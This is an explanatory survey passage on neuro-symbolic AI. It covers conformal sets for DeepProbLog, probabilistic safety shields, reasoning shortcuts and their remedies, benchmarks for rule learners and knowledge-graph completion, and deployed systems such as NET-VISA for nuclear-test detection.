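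DeepProbLog gives a similar guarantee. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, point out that DeepProbLog assigns zero probability to labels that violate its rules, such as a total of 11 for the digits 7 and 5. But the rules apply to the digits as the network reads them, so if the network mistakes a 7 for a 1, the program adds correctly and still returns the wrong total.

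### Sets that contain the truth at a chosen rate

Conformal prediction deals with such mistakes by returning a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. To choose the set, it needs calibration examples, which have known answers and were not used to train the network.

For each of 99 examples, the procedure subtracts from 1 the probability that the system assigned to the correct answer. With a target of 90%, it then takes the 90th smallest result. If that value is 0.85, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. In the digit example, the set of totals is {3, 9}, with probabilities 0.72 and 0.18.

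This works if the new case and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case's value then has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest of 100 values. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate or overconfident, because poor predictions only make the sets larger. It can fail if the new images come from a different camera. It is also an average over all cases, so coverage for one kind of handwriting can be well below 90%.

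Separate sets for digits and totals can contradict each other. Suppose that, after calibration on digits, we keep every digit with a probability of at least 0.05. All four pairs from the first table remain, but two of them have totals outside the set of totals, {3, 9}. COCOCO, a method from Bortolotti and colleagues, removes pairs whose totals are not in that set, and totals that no remaining pair can produce. Here it keeps the pairs (1, 2) and (7, 2), with totals 3 and 9. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that one pass makes the sets consistent and removes no more than necessary.

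The revised sets have a weaker guarantee. If each of the original sets misses the truth at most 10% of the time, both contain it at least 80% of the time. When both do, the revision keeps the true digits and the true total, because they are consistent with each other. The 80% guarantee therefore depends on the rules being correct, as well as on exchangeable examples with known digits and totals.

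Bortolotti and colleagues tested the method with DeepProbLog, with a 90% target for each original set. Here a "combination" is one complete assignment of values to the intermediate concepts:

| Task | Combinations in set | Contains the right one | Labels in set | Contains the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 2.90 | 83% | 1.60 | 88% |
| Restaurant reviews | 53.49 | 83% | 2.31 | 87% |
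| Digits, prone to shortcuts | 12.13 | 90% | 1.55 | 90% |

On the X-rays, DeepProbLog's top prediction for the combination of symptoms was correct only 47% of the time. On the digit task, its top prediction was correct for 72% of the labels but only 13% of the digit pairs. From a set of 12 pairs out of 100, a reader can at least see that the digits are uncertain, but a set of 53 combinations for a restaurant review is hard to use.

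The guarantee weakens gradually if the rules are incomplete. In one set of photographs, dogs and horses have the same listed attributes, as do cars and trucks, so the attributes alone can't distinguish dogs from horses or cars from trucks. The guaranteed rate for the label falls to 62%, though the measured rate was 89%.

A variant lets the user limit the size of the sets and then chooses the target rates to fit. On the X-rays, sets of at most two labels contained the right label 91% of the time, and sets of at most five combinations contained the right combination 89% of the time. The guaranteed rates were 82% and 77%.

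### Shields for agents that act

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. Its policy gives the probability that it will take each action in a given situation. A traditional shield blocks every action that a rule classifies as unsafe, so the rule must classify each action as definitely safe or unsafe. Yang and colleagues instead use a ProbLog program to compute the probability that each action is safe.

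In one of their examples, a network gives a probability of 0.8 that there is an obstacle in front of a car. A rule states that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The shield multiplies the probability of each action by its safety and divides by the total:

```
new probability of a = P(safe | a) × old probability of a / P(safe)
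```

Suppose two actions are equally likely and are safe with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. Multiplying each action's probability by its probability of being safe gives 0.45 and 0.25, which add up to 0.70, so the new probabilities are 0.45/0.70 = 0.64 and 0.25/0.70 = 0.36. The chance of a safe action rises from 0.70 to about 0.76.

Yang and colleagues prove that this shield never makes a policy less safe, according to the program's own probabilities. The improvement equals the variance of the actions' safety divided by their average safety, here 0.04/0.70 = 0.057, and a variance can't be negative. If all actions are equally dangerous, the variance is zero and the shield changes nothing. The shield rules out an action only if its safety is exactly zero. In the example, the agent still takes the riskier action more than a third of the time.

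The proof concerns the probability of safety that the program computes, so in practice the guarantee depends on how accurate the rules and the network's perception are. If an obstacle is ahead and the network gives it a probability of 0.1, the program rates accelerating as 91% safe, and the shield may make a crash more likely. A second theorem guarantees that training converges to an optimal policy, but only when the safety information is perfect in every situation.

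Yang and colleagues tested the shield in two grid games and a car-racing game, with sensor networks that were more than 99% accurate. They also added a penalty for unsafe policies to the training objective. With these noisy sensors, the agent broke the safety rules 51% less often during training than an unshielded agent, and 24.5% less often than one with a traditional shield. Perfect sensors gave similar reductions, 50% and 26%, so most of the remaining violations had other causes. In the racing game, for example, the sensors didn't capture the car's inertia, and the traditional shield caused 18% more violations than no shield.

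Looking further ahead helps but soon becomes expensive, as a test in a Pacman-like game showed:

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Time per evaluation | Violations (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | not tested |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids the larger circuits by shielding whole courses of action, such as driving to the next intersection. The probability that a course of action is safe is the product of the probabilities that its steps are safe, averaged over the ways it might unfold. Ten steps that are each 95% safe are together only about 60% safe. The system learns these longer-term probabilities from experience, using the one-step shield's output at each step, without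 a model of the whole environment's behavior.

In a simulated town where the agent sometimes repeated its last move regardless of what it chose, this method led to 75% fewer violations than the one-step shield. Training the safety estimates in advance raised the reduction to 98%. The researchers prove that the long-term probabilities have exactly one correct value if every course of action ends within a fixed number of steps, but they give no error bound for the learned estimates. The experiments also assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, so they don't show how the method performs when a network fails to detect a pedestrian.

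## When a model gives right answers with wrong concepts

Engineers usually train a network and a program together on final answers alone, so nothing in the training checks the statements in between. Suppose a health authority wants to know whether a meeting between two people could spread an infection. It could if exactly one of them is infected, because one person has to pass the infection on and the other has to be able to catch it. A network reads each person's chest scan, and two rules do the rest:

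```
nn(scan_reader, [X], S, [infected, healthy]) :: status(X,S).
risky(X,Y) :- status(X,infected), status(Y,healthy).
risky(X,Y) :- status(X,healthy), status(Y,infected).
```

The training data contain pairs of scans and whether each meeting was risky, but not who was infected. Now take a network that reads every infected person's scan as healthy and every healthy person's scan as infected:

| Ana | Ben | Network's reading of Ana | Network's reading of Ben | Program's answer | Correct answer |
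|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infected | infected | healthy | healthy | not risky | not risky |
| infected | healthy | healthy | infected | risky | risky |
| healthy | infected | infected | healthy | risky | risky |
| healthy | healthy | infected | infected | not risky | not risky |

The program gets every answer right, and its rules are correct and easy to read, but the trained network labels healthy people "infected" and infected people "healthy". If the authority later uses the same network to decide whom to isolate, it will isolate exactly the healthy people.

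This is a reasoning shortcut, in which a model predicts the right labels but assigns the wrong meanings to the intermediate concepts. The example, where the label is the exclusive-or of two hidden concepts, is one of several in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026).

More scans of the same kind don't help, because the inverted network already fits them perfectly. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) distinguishes shortcuts from ordinary errors, which lower the fit and which better training or more examples can remove. If the initial weights favour neither output, training is as likely to produce the inverted network as the correct one, because swapping the two outputs turns one network into the other. The exposure and transmission probabilities that Ben's records could not determine were non-identifiable in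 the same sense, but here the data don't determine what a word means.

The problem extends beyond DeepProbLog. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) argues that it can affect any system trained only on labels whenever the rules allow wrong concepts to produce the right label. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model satisfies a rule of the form "if P then Q" by never asserting P. For example, if a rule requires every reported infection to have a source, a model can satisfy it by never reporting an infection.

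### Counting the shortcuts

To count shortcuts, researchers describe what a network has learned as a map from the true concepts to the concepts it reports. A map is deterministic if each combination of true concepts always produces the same combination of reported concepts. A deterministic shortcut is a deterministic map, other than the correct one, that gives the right label for every combination in the training data.

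If one network sees both scans at once, it can read each of the four combinations of statuses in four ways, which gives 4^4 = 256 maps. A map fits the labels if it reads each risky combination as one of the two risky ones and each safe combination as one of the two safe ones. This leaves two choices for each of the four combinations, so 2^4 = 16 maps fit, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the network reads each scan separately, there are only four maps: correct, inverted, "everyone is infected" and "everyone is healthy". The last two fail on risky meetings, so the inverted map is the only shortcut.

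If the data cover every combination and the network can learn any map, the general formula is

```
number of deterministic shortcuts = Π M^M − 1
```

where the product runs over the labels, and M is the number of combinations that lead to each label. For the sums of two digits in the previous section, this gives about 5 × 10^78 shortcuts if one network reads both images at once. If the same network reads each image separately, there are none. Two images of the digit d have the total 2d, which forces the network to read d correctly.

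Marconato and colleagues identify four things that determine the number of shortcuts: the rules, the combinations that occur in the data, the training objective, and the maps the network can learn. One of their small examples shows the effect of the data. The network reads each digit separately, and the data contain only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Ten readings of the first pair and six of the second give the right sums, so 60 maps fit the data and 59 of them are shortcuts. One shortcut reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6. Adding two more sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, removes all 59.

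### When it is enough to exclude deterministic shortcuts

A network can also divide its probability between several readings, and the count doesn't include these mixtures. But Marconato and colleagues report a 2025 theorem that, for certain kinds of model, if there are no deterministic shortcuts, there are no others.

In probabilistic logic, a correct label gets probability 1 only if every reading with positive probability leads to that label. So if a mixture fits perfectly, picking any one of its readings for each true combination gives a deterministic map that also fits. If the correct map is the only deterministic map that fits, the mixture can't contain any wrong readings.

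The theorem covers DeepProbLog and fuzzy-logic systems that use suitable operators. It assumes that the input determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that the model reaches the best possible fit on unlimited data.

With finite data, a 2023 result gives a weaker guarantee when the same network classifies k inputs separately. It requires that k copies of one concept never lead to the same label as k copies of another. Sums of digits meet this condition, but risky meetings don't, because a meeting is safe whether both people are infected or both are healthy. If the condition holds, the error rate for concepts is at most on the order of the k-th root of the error rate for labels. For two digits, a 1% error rate for totals is thus compatible with an error rate on the order of 10% for digits. The number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/ε^k, where ε is the acceptable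 error rate for concepts, so halving ε takes about four times as many examples with two digits and about 256 times as many with eight.

### What trained models do

Counting shortcuts shows which ones fit the data, but not how often training finds them. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) tested this on digit arithmetic tasks from rsbench, a collection of benchmarks for reasoning shortcuts. Xu trained standard models on labels alone, with ten random seeds per task, and looked for cases where a model got the label right but the digits wrong.

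In 94 of 40,000 evaluations, a model took a shortcut, giving the right answer with wrong concepts. All 94 involved the label 0 in multiplication, which shows only that at least one digit is 0, so the other can be anything. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, every shortcut moved to 7. Twelve other labels were also ambiguous in theory but produced no shortcuts.

The errors were rare, and many may be ordinary misreadings that happened not to affect the label. Xu simulated independent mistakes at each model's own error rates and found 6.2 such cases per seed, compared with 9.4 in the trained models. Independent mistakes can therefore account for about two thirds of the observed cases. The trained models had more cases than the simulation in all ten seeds, so training contributed some of them.

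Results are much worse on other tasks. On the shortcut-prone digit task in the previous section, DeepProbLog got far more labels right than digit pairs, so a user who saw only the labels would greatly overestimate how well the system reads digits. Bortolotti and colleagues warn that models with shortcuts can be confident about wrong concepts even when their labels are accurate.

Wrong concepts do no harm as long as the rules and the kind of data stay the same and only the labels matter, but they cause failures when someone reuses them. In an example based on BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights gets every decision right. If engineers put the same network in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on during emergencies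 even when pedestrians are on the road.

Marconato and colleagues say it is hard to tell how common shortcuts are in real applications, although researchers have found them in many benchmarks.

### Remedies

The effect of several remedies can be worked out exactly for the risky meetings. This table gives the number of deterministic shortcuts that remain:

| Training signal | One network reads both scans | Each scan read separately |
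|---|---|---|
| Label "risky" only | 15 | 1 |
| Plus reconstruction of the scans | 3 | 1 |
| Plus a second label, "at least one is infected" | 3 | 0 |
| Plus known statuses for one risky combination | 7 | 0 |

Reconstruction also requires the model to rebuild the input from the concepts it outputs. This rules out maps that merge different combinations, since one set of concepts can't be turned back into two different pairs of scans. It doesn't rule out the inverted map, which merges nothing. Reconstruction is also impractical for street scenes, where a few concepts can't determine the picture. Contrastive learning trains the network to give altered versions of one image the same concepts and different images different concepts. This has a similar effect, but without a guarantee.

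The second label is an example of training on several tasks at once. It excludes the inverted map, which would turn two healthy people into two infected ones. But someone has to collect the extra labels, and no efficient method is known for designing a set of tasks that removes every shortcut. Another option is to add rules that separate the concepts, but this isn't always possible, since changing the rule for addition would make it a different task. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) proposes adding background knowledge about the concepts as a preference instead of a strict rule.

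The most obvious remedy is to label concepts directly. If the network processes each scan separately, one labelled case is enough to identify which output means "infected". If it processes the scans together, a label for one combination of statuses doesn't identify the others, and in the worst case every combination needs a label. The full BDD-OIA task has 20 yes-or-no concepts, which give about a million combinations.

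*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit as an anchor, to keep a network from, for example, reading every pair that adds up to 10 as an 8 and a 2. A guarantee for this kind of method assumes that images of the same concept form separate clusters in the network's internal representation.

The architectural remedy is to read each object separately, and the table shows how much this can achieve without concept labels. The input must divide into independent objects. Two scans are already separate, but in a street scene another system must first find the pedestrians and lights, and it can make mistakes.

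Marconato and colleagues list ten strategies for preventing shortcuts and the benchmarks on which researchers have tried them. Concept labels and labelled prototypes prevented all shortcuts in the arithmetic tasks and in two sets of images of simple shapes. On BDD-OIA, researchers tried four of the strategies, and none prevented every shortcut. There were no results for the other six.

The remedies are even less reliable if the system learns the rules as well as the concepts, because correct concepts don't guarantee correct rules. For example, if the training data contain no meetings between two infected people, the system can learn "at least one is infected" instead of "exactly one is infected", even if the network classifies every scan correctly.

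### Why independent concepts hide the uncertainty

If no remedy removes a shortcut, the model's predictions for the concepts involved should at least be uncertain. For a risky meeting, it could give probability 0.5 to "Ana is infected and Ben is healthy" and 0.5 to the reverse. The label would still be right every time, and anyone who looked at the predicted statuses would see that they don't identify who is infected.

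Most systems can't represent this, because they predict each concept independently given the input. Let p and q be the network's probabilities that Ana and Ben are infected. The program then computes

```
P(not risky) = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)
```

As with the blurred digits in the previous section, p = q = 0.5 gives 0.5 instead of 0. For the result to be 0, both products must be 0, so one person must be infected with probability 1 and the other with probability 0. Because the model treats the concepts as independent, it can fit the labels perfectly only if it is certain who is infected, even though it has no evidence for its choice.

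A model that treats concepts as independent can still express some kinds of uncertainty. If a car has to stop for a red light or a pedestrian, the model can give the red light a probability of 1 and the pedestrian a probability of 0.5, since the car has to stop whether or not the pedestrian is there. But it can't give a probability of 1 to at least one of them being present while leaving open which one. Marconato and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that for most ways of deriving labels from concepts, the independence assumption prevents a model from expressing uncertainty between its shortcuts.

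One solution, called BEARS, trains several networks and rewards them for using different concepts to get the same labels. Averaging their predictions captures dependence between concepts, even though each network still treats them as independent. If one network reads the scans correctly and another inverts them, the average gives the two probabilities of 0.5 above. Where the labels do determine a concept, the networks give the same answer and the average stays confident. Five to ten networks were enough. A newer system, NeSyDM, needs only one network, which fills in the concepts step by step so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. It did as well as or better than BEARS at matching its confidence to its accuracy and at predicting concepts on new kinds of data.

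*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) takes equal probabilities as the ideal for concepts that the labels can't tell apart. The data don't support equal probabilities over any other split, just as they didn't support the even split between Ana and Ben in the parcel program. But users can see from equal probabilities that the labels don't settle the concepts, and which concepts are worth labelling. Choosing concepts to label this way took fewer annotations than choosing them by an ordinary model's uncertainty, which is often uninformative.

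### Checking the rules before training

Since the number of shortcuts depends on the rules and the data, people can look for them before training a model. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) ask whether the intended assignment of meanings is the only one that satisfies the constraints. They consider only one-to-one assignments, in which no two classes of image get the same meaning.

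In the first example, images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 appear only in the sums 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. There are eight ways to assign a different digit to each class of image that satisfy both sums. Labelling one class with its true digit leaves two possible assignments, and also labelling a class from the other sum leaves only the correct one.

Takemura and colleagues prove that rules can exclude wrong concepts only if no two values can change places, but they give a counterexample to show that this condition isn't sufficient. Suppose there are three classes, and the rules require only that the second is one more than the first and the third one more than the second, where 0 follows 2. The assignments (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all fit, although swapping two values in any of them breaks a rule.

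The first algorithm gives the constraints to a solver for stable models and asks for any solution other than the intended one. If the solver finds one, a second algorithm pins down the meaning of a class on which the two solutions differ. The process repeats until only the intended solution is left, which takes at most k rounds when there are k shortcuts.

Deciding whether a set of constraints is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single alternative solution proves that a shortcut exists and is easy to check, but no known method can always prove in polynomial time that there are none. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, like exact inference in the worst case, and finding the smallest set of additions from a given list that removes all shortcuts is NP-hard. The rsbench collection includes a tool that estimates the count with a statistical bound on its error, but the tool assumes that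 the network processes each object separately.

Takemura and colleagues also study symmetries, which are ways of exchanging values that turn every solution into another solution. Xu objects that their definition needs one shared set of values, whereas real benchmarks mix colours, shapes and sizes. In one such benchmark, padding the sets to equal length made 90.91% of solution pairs look unrelated by any symmetry, when the correct figure was 0%. The objection concerns how to explain and group shortcuts, and doesn't affect the search for alternative solutions.

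### What reading the rules leaves unchecked

Someone who inspects the scan program can verify the rule that a meeting is risky when exactly one person is infected, but the rules don't show that the network has reversed the two words. The system's explanations don't reveal it either, because they use the same words. For example, the car that stops for a pedestrian reports a red light as its reason. Formal verification has the same gap, because a proof that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is true doesn't show that it stops for actual pedestrians.

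The most direct evidence comes from testing the network on examples with known concepts and tabulating which concepts it confuses. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 randomly chosen scans with known statuses are enough to estimate the network's accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. A handful of scans would be enough to identify the inverted network. The estimate applies to scans from the same source, so a hospital with a different scanner would need its own test.

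When the correct concepts aren't known, one can train several networks and compare the concepts they predict. If the networks all fit the labels perfectly but disagree about the concepts, at least one has learned a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence that they have learned the right concepts. If five scan readers each settled at random on the correct or the inverted map, all five would agree one time in 16, and in half of those cases they would all be wrong.

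## Performance on benchmarks and in practical use

A program can have readable rules, exact answers and correctly labelled concepts, and still predict worse than a neural network or take much longer to learn. Published comparisons only partly show how large these disadvantages are, because many test logical systems only against one another.

### Rule learners compared with one another

In 2013, Bellodi and Riguzzi tested their rule learner SLIPCOVER on five datasets, measuring AUC-ROC and AUC-PR. AUC-ROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUC-PR is the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct, averaged as the threshold for a positive prediction varies. Guessing gives roughly the share of true cases in the data.

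AUC-ROC and AUC-PR can give very different impressions of the same system. In the university data, the task is to find 113 true pairs of adviser and student among 16,714 candidates. SLIPCOVER's AUC-ROC is high, at 0.93, yet on average 7% of the false pairs, about 1,160 of 16,601, rank above a true pair. Its AUC-PR is only 0.13, though this is about 19 times what guessing would give and the best of all the systems in the test.

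This table compares SLIPCOVER with the most accurate Markov logic learner on four of the datasets:

| Task | SLIPCOVER, AUC-PR | Time | Markov logic, AUC-PR | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations in HIV | 0.82 | 7 min | 0.37 | 11 s |
| University advisers | 0.13 | 4 min | 0.07 | 2.7 h |
| Chemicals that cause mutations | 0.95 | 20.9 h | 0.95 | 3 min |
| Type of hepatitis | 0.80 | 2 min | 0.53 | 25 h |

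SLIPCOVER, which learns probabilistic logic programs, was usually more accurate than the Markov logic learners, but neither approach was reliably faster. On a dataset of chemicals, SLIPCOVER needed almost 21 hours to match what one Markov logic learner achieved in three minutes. Another Markov logic learner ran out of memory on that dataset and on a collection of web pages.

The rules learned from the HIV data could also be checked against known patterns. According to the medical literature, three of the six mutations tend to occur together, and so do two of the others. SLIPCOVER needed about 40 rules on average to find both groups, while two of its competitors found only one group.

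LIFTCOVER considers only programs that allow lifted inference, often without losing accuracy. In its developers' tests, it matched or beat SLIPCOVER's AUC-ROC on nine of 12 datasets. On the university data, it cut the learning time from 1,069 seconds to 8 and raised the AUC-PR from 0.163 to 0.220. On a dataset about carcinogenic chemicals, it cut the time from seven hours to eight seconds, but the AUC-PR fell from 0.745 to 0.672. The developers think a smaller language can help by leaving less room for overfitting. Three of the 12 datasets have at most 40 examples, so small differences on those mean little.

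### Neural networks on the same kind of data

None of these tests included a neural network. *Stacked Structure Learning for Lifted Relational Neural Networks*, from *Stacked Structure Learning for Lifted Relational Neural Networks* (2017), 

is a method that learns weighted logical rules and builds a neural network out of them. On 72 datasets, each with several thousand molecules labelled by whether they inhibit the growth of a type of tumour, these networks predicted more accurately than two older rule learners, nFOIL and kFOIL.

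For the university data, *Neural Networks for Relational Data* (2019) reports AUC-ROC scores between 0.87 and 0.96 for three neural models. SLIPCOVER's 0.93 and LIFTCOVER's 0.98 are in the same range, although the experiments may have used different data splits or false pairs. The ranking among neural models also varies. In *Non-Parametric Learning of Lifted Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2020), a relational version of the restricted Boltzmann machine, an older type of network, clearly beat lifted relational neural networks on chemical and citation data.

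These results are at least six years old and come mostly from small datasets. They suggest that using rules lowers accuracy only slightly on such data, but they are weak evidence about current networks.

### Filling gaps in knowledge graphs

More recent comparisons use knowledge graphs, which are large collections of facts that each link two things by a relation, such as "Bob lives in London". These graphs are incomplete, so the task is to answer queries like "Where was Einstein born?" when the graph doesn't contain the answer.

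Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026), in *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*, studied AnyBURL, a leading rule learner for this task. It takes random walks through the graph and turns the paths into rules by replacing names with variables. One such rule predicts that people speak the language of the place where they live:

```
speaks(X,Z) :- lives_in(X,Y), spoken_in(Z,Y).
```

A rule's confidence is the share of its predictions that the graph already contains. AnyBURL gives each candidate answer the confidence of the most confident rule that derives it. If two rules with confidences 0.6 and 0.5 both predict that Bob speaks Dutch, the score is 0.6, whereas a ProbLog program that treats them as independent causes would give 0.8. AnyBURL's scores are useful for ranking answers, but they are not probabilities under the distribution semantics, and the guarantees for that semantics don't cover them.

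The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A query scores 1 if the correct answer ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The table combines the results of Eiter and colleagues with those in *Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* (2026). WN18RR contains facts about English words, and the other two graphs contain general knowledge.

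| Method | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE (embedding) | 0.472 | 0.324 | 0.494 |
| SpeedE (embedding) | 0.493 | 0.327 | 0.414 |
| NBFNet (graph network) | 0.539 | 0.392 | 0.368 |
| A*Net (graph network) | 0.512 | 0.399 | 0.362 |
| AnyBURL, in the diffusion paper | 0.412 | 0.413 | 0.461 |
| AnyBURL, in Eiter and colleagues | 0.496 | 0.332 | 0.566 |

Embedding models represent each entity and each relation as a list of numbers and use these lists to compute how plausible a fact is. Graph networks pass information along the links between entities.

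The two papers' scores for AnyBURL differ by more than most of the gaps between methods. Depending on which paper's score is used, AnyBURL either beats all four neural models on FB15k-237 or trails both graph networks. On WN18RR, it either trails all four or beats both embedding models. Different settings, such as the time allowed for learning, may explain the discrepancy. Eiter and colleagues gave AnyBURL up to an hour and found that its scores usually levelled off well before that. On YAGO3-10, AnyBURL is far ahead of the graph networks in both papers. Rules are therefore competitive with embeddings on these benchmarks, but it is unclear whether they are behind graph networks.

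Rules also have an advantage when new people or places join the graph. *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) notes that most embedding models can't handle entities they didn't see in training, whereas a rule with variables applies to them immediately. It also notes that finding and evaluating rules takes a lot of computation on large graphs, and that fixed templates limit what the rules can express.

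AnyBURL learned about six million rules from 272,115 facts in FB15k-237, or more than 20 rules per fact. Eiter and colleagues tested how many rules AnyBURL needs by keeping those that correctly predicted the most training facts. On WN18RR, the best 64 of about 70,000 rules gave a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.418, compared with 0.496 for the full set. On FB15k-237, 5,338 rules gave an MRR of 0.200, compared with 0.332 for the full set.

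When the target is a very small set of rules, stopping the search early works much worse than this selection. On YAGO3-10, the first 2,742 rules that AnyBURL found gave an MRR of 0.055, while the same number selected from the full set gave 0.461. Selecting rules by a measure of their accuracy can also fail. On WN18RR, the top 1% of rules by one such measure produced only 6% of the correct answers, so the MRR was 0.058, even though the rules ranked the correct answers they did produce very well.

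Gentili's doctoral thesis at the University of Ferrara, *Scalable, probabilistic, and explainable Machine Learning*, also applied LIFTCOVER+, an improved version of LIFTCOVER, to full probabilistic learning on knowledge graphs. The thesis omits results for configurations that could not solve the task, so the method did not work in every setting.

### Language models that write the program

Choosing the relations and writing the rules takes expertise. A language model can now draft both from a description in ordinary English, and the program can then do the inference.

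*Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method. The programs are in WebPPL, a general probabilistic programming language, and not in a logical one like ProbLog. Given a scenario, the method works as follows:

1. The language model lists the hidden factors, the observations and the quantities to predict.
2. It writes a WebPPL program that describes how the hidden factors produce the observations.
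3. The program runs and computes probabilities for the hidden factors and the predictions.
4. These probabilities serve as training targets for a language model.

After this training, the language model's own probabilities were closer to those of the programs, but the programs may be wrong. For example, if a scenario puts Ana and Ben on the same bus but the language model writes a program that treats their exposures as independent, the program still runs without an error, and training on its output teaches the model the wrong probabilities.

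The method also changes what the probabilistic program guarantees. If the program answers the user's question, its probabilities are at least consistent with one another. This consistency is not guaranteed if the program only supplies training targets, because the language model then answers alone.

Language models can also propose rules for knowledge graphs. ChatRule, a system of this kind, appears among the competitors in *Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models*, with very uneven results:

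| Method | Family | Kinship | UMLS (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatRule | 0.906 | 0.325 | 0.775 |
| AnyBURL | 0.940 | 0.659 | 0.688 |
| RotatE (embedding) | 0.867 | 0.662 | 0.742 |
| GRiD | 0.953 | 0.672 | 0.835 |

On the medical data, ChatRule's MRR was higher than AnyBURL's, but on Kinship it was only half of AnyBURL's. GRiD, the paper's own system, did best on all three datasets. GRiD uses a diffusion model, a neural network that starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a rule. Its training rewards rules that are accurate and cover many facts. The neural network is used only to find the explicit rules that produce the predictions.

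Some rule learners invent new relations and leave them without meaningful names. In a thesis, Gentili asked seven language models to suggest names, which people and other language models then judged. A bad name doesn't affect the probabilities the program computes, but it can mislead a reader.

### Detecting nuclear tests

NET-VISA is the most important practical example because it is in use. It analyses signals from about 150 seismic stations that monitor compliance with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Russell's *The Future of AI* shows the whole model in 14 statements about events, stations and detections.

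The model describes how events produce signals:

- A random number of events occurs in a given period. Each is an earthquake with probability 0.999 and otherwise an explosion.
- An earthquake can happen at any depth down to 700 km, and its location follows a map of where earthquakes are likely. An explosion happens at the surface and can be anywhere on Earth.
- A station is more or less likely to detect an event depending on its magnitude, depth and distance. Stations also produce false detections from noise.
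- A signal arrives at the time of the event plus the travel time, with some random error. Similar statements cover its strength and direction.

NET-VISA infers the events that best explain the detections. It must also infer how many events there were, whereas the outbreak program is given a list of people.

A simplified calculation shows how the parts combine. Suppose the signals establish that an event happened within 1 km of the surface, and nothing else is known about it. Only one earthquake in 700 is that shallow under the model, but every explosion is. The probability of an explosion then rises from 0.001 to

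```
0.001 / ( 0.001 + 0.999 / 700 ) = 0.41
```

In practice, the estimate of the depth has an error of its own, and the location matters as well.

Russell compares NET-VISA with the previous United Nations system by the fraction of events each misses at each magnitude, a sensible measure for a treaty that bans even small explosions. He also shows where NET-VISA placed the North Korean test of February 2013, alongside the experts' consensus and the tunnel entrance, but a single event is weak evidence of general accuracy. He states that NET-VISA became the treaty's operational system on 1 January, without giving the year. That makes it a deployed system, although the claim comes from one of its developers rather than the organisation that runs the monitoring.

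The example supports relational probability models more than it supports learning rules from data, because the model's structure comes from what geophysicists already knew about how seismic waves travel.

### Maps and biological networks

StaR Maps have so far only been demonstrated. *StaR Maps* (Flade, Kohaut and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that digital maps rarely include information about their accuracy. The system generates 50 slightly shifted versions of a map and measures, for example, the distance from a given point to the nearest road in each. It summarises these distances by a mean and a standard deviation, which a probabilistic logic program can use.

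If a point's distance from the road is normally distributed with a mean of 40 metres and a standard deviation of 10 metres, the probability that it is more than 30 metres away is 0.84. In the paper's example, a drone may fly over parks, or close to both a main road and its pilot. The program computes how likely each point is to satisfy these conditions.

Repeating the measurements at every point would take too long, so the system measures some points and estimates the rest. On a regular grid, the computing time grows with the square of the resolution. A statistical model that chooses the most uncertain points to measure next reached good accuracy with fewer measurements but needed careful tuning.

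The experiments used real maps from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers edit, with artificial errors that had the same distribution for every feature. Flade and colleagues call this a "stark simplification". They tested how well the system estimates distances and showed its answers for four places, including a park and a railway station. No drone used these answers in flight, so the experiments don't show whether the system makes flights safer.

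In biology, ProbLog is a research tool that its developers tested on real data. Kimmig and colleagues applied it to Biomine, a network of about a million genes, proteins, observable traits and other biological concepts. The links come from public databases, and each has a probability. A biologist can ask how likely it is that some chain of links connects a gene to a disease, and the most probable chain serves as an explanation.

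Kimmig and colleagues had to improve the first version of ProbLog considerably to make such queries practical, and they evaluated its performance on large networks. Later tests by Renkens and colleagues showed that even good approximations often leave wide bounds on the probability. Even a precise answer would depend on the probabilities of the links and on the assumption that the links are independent. Only laboratory work could show whether a highly ranked connection is real.

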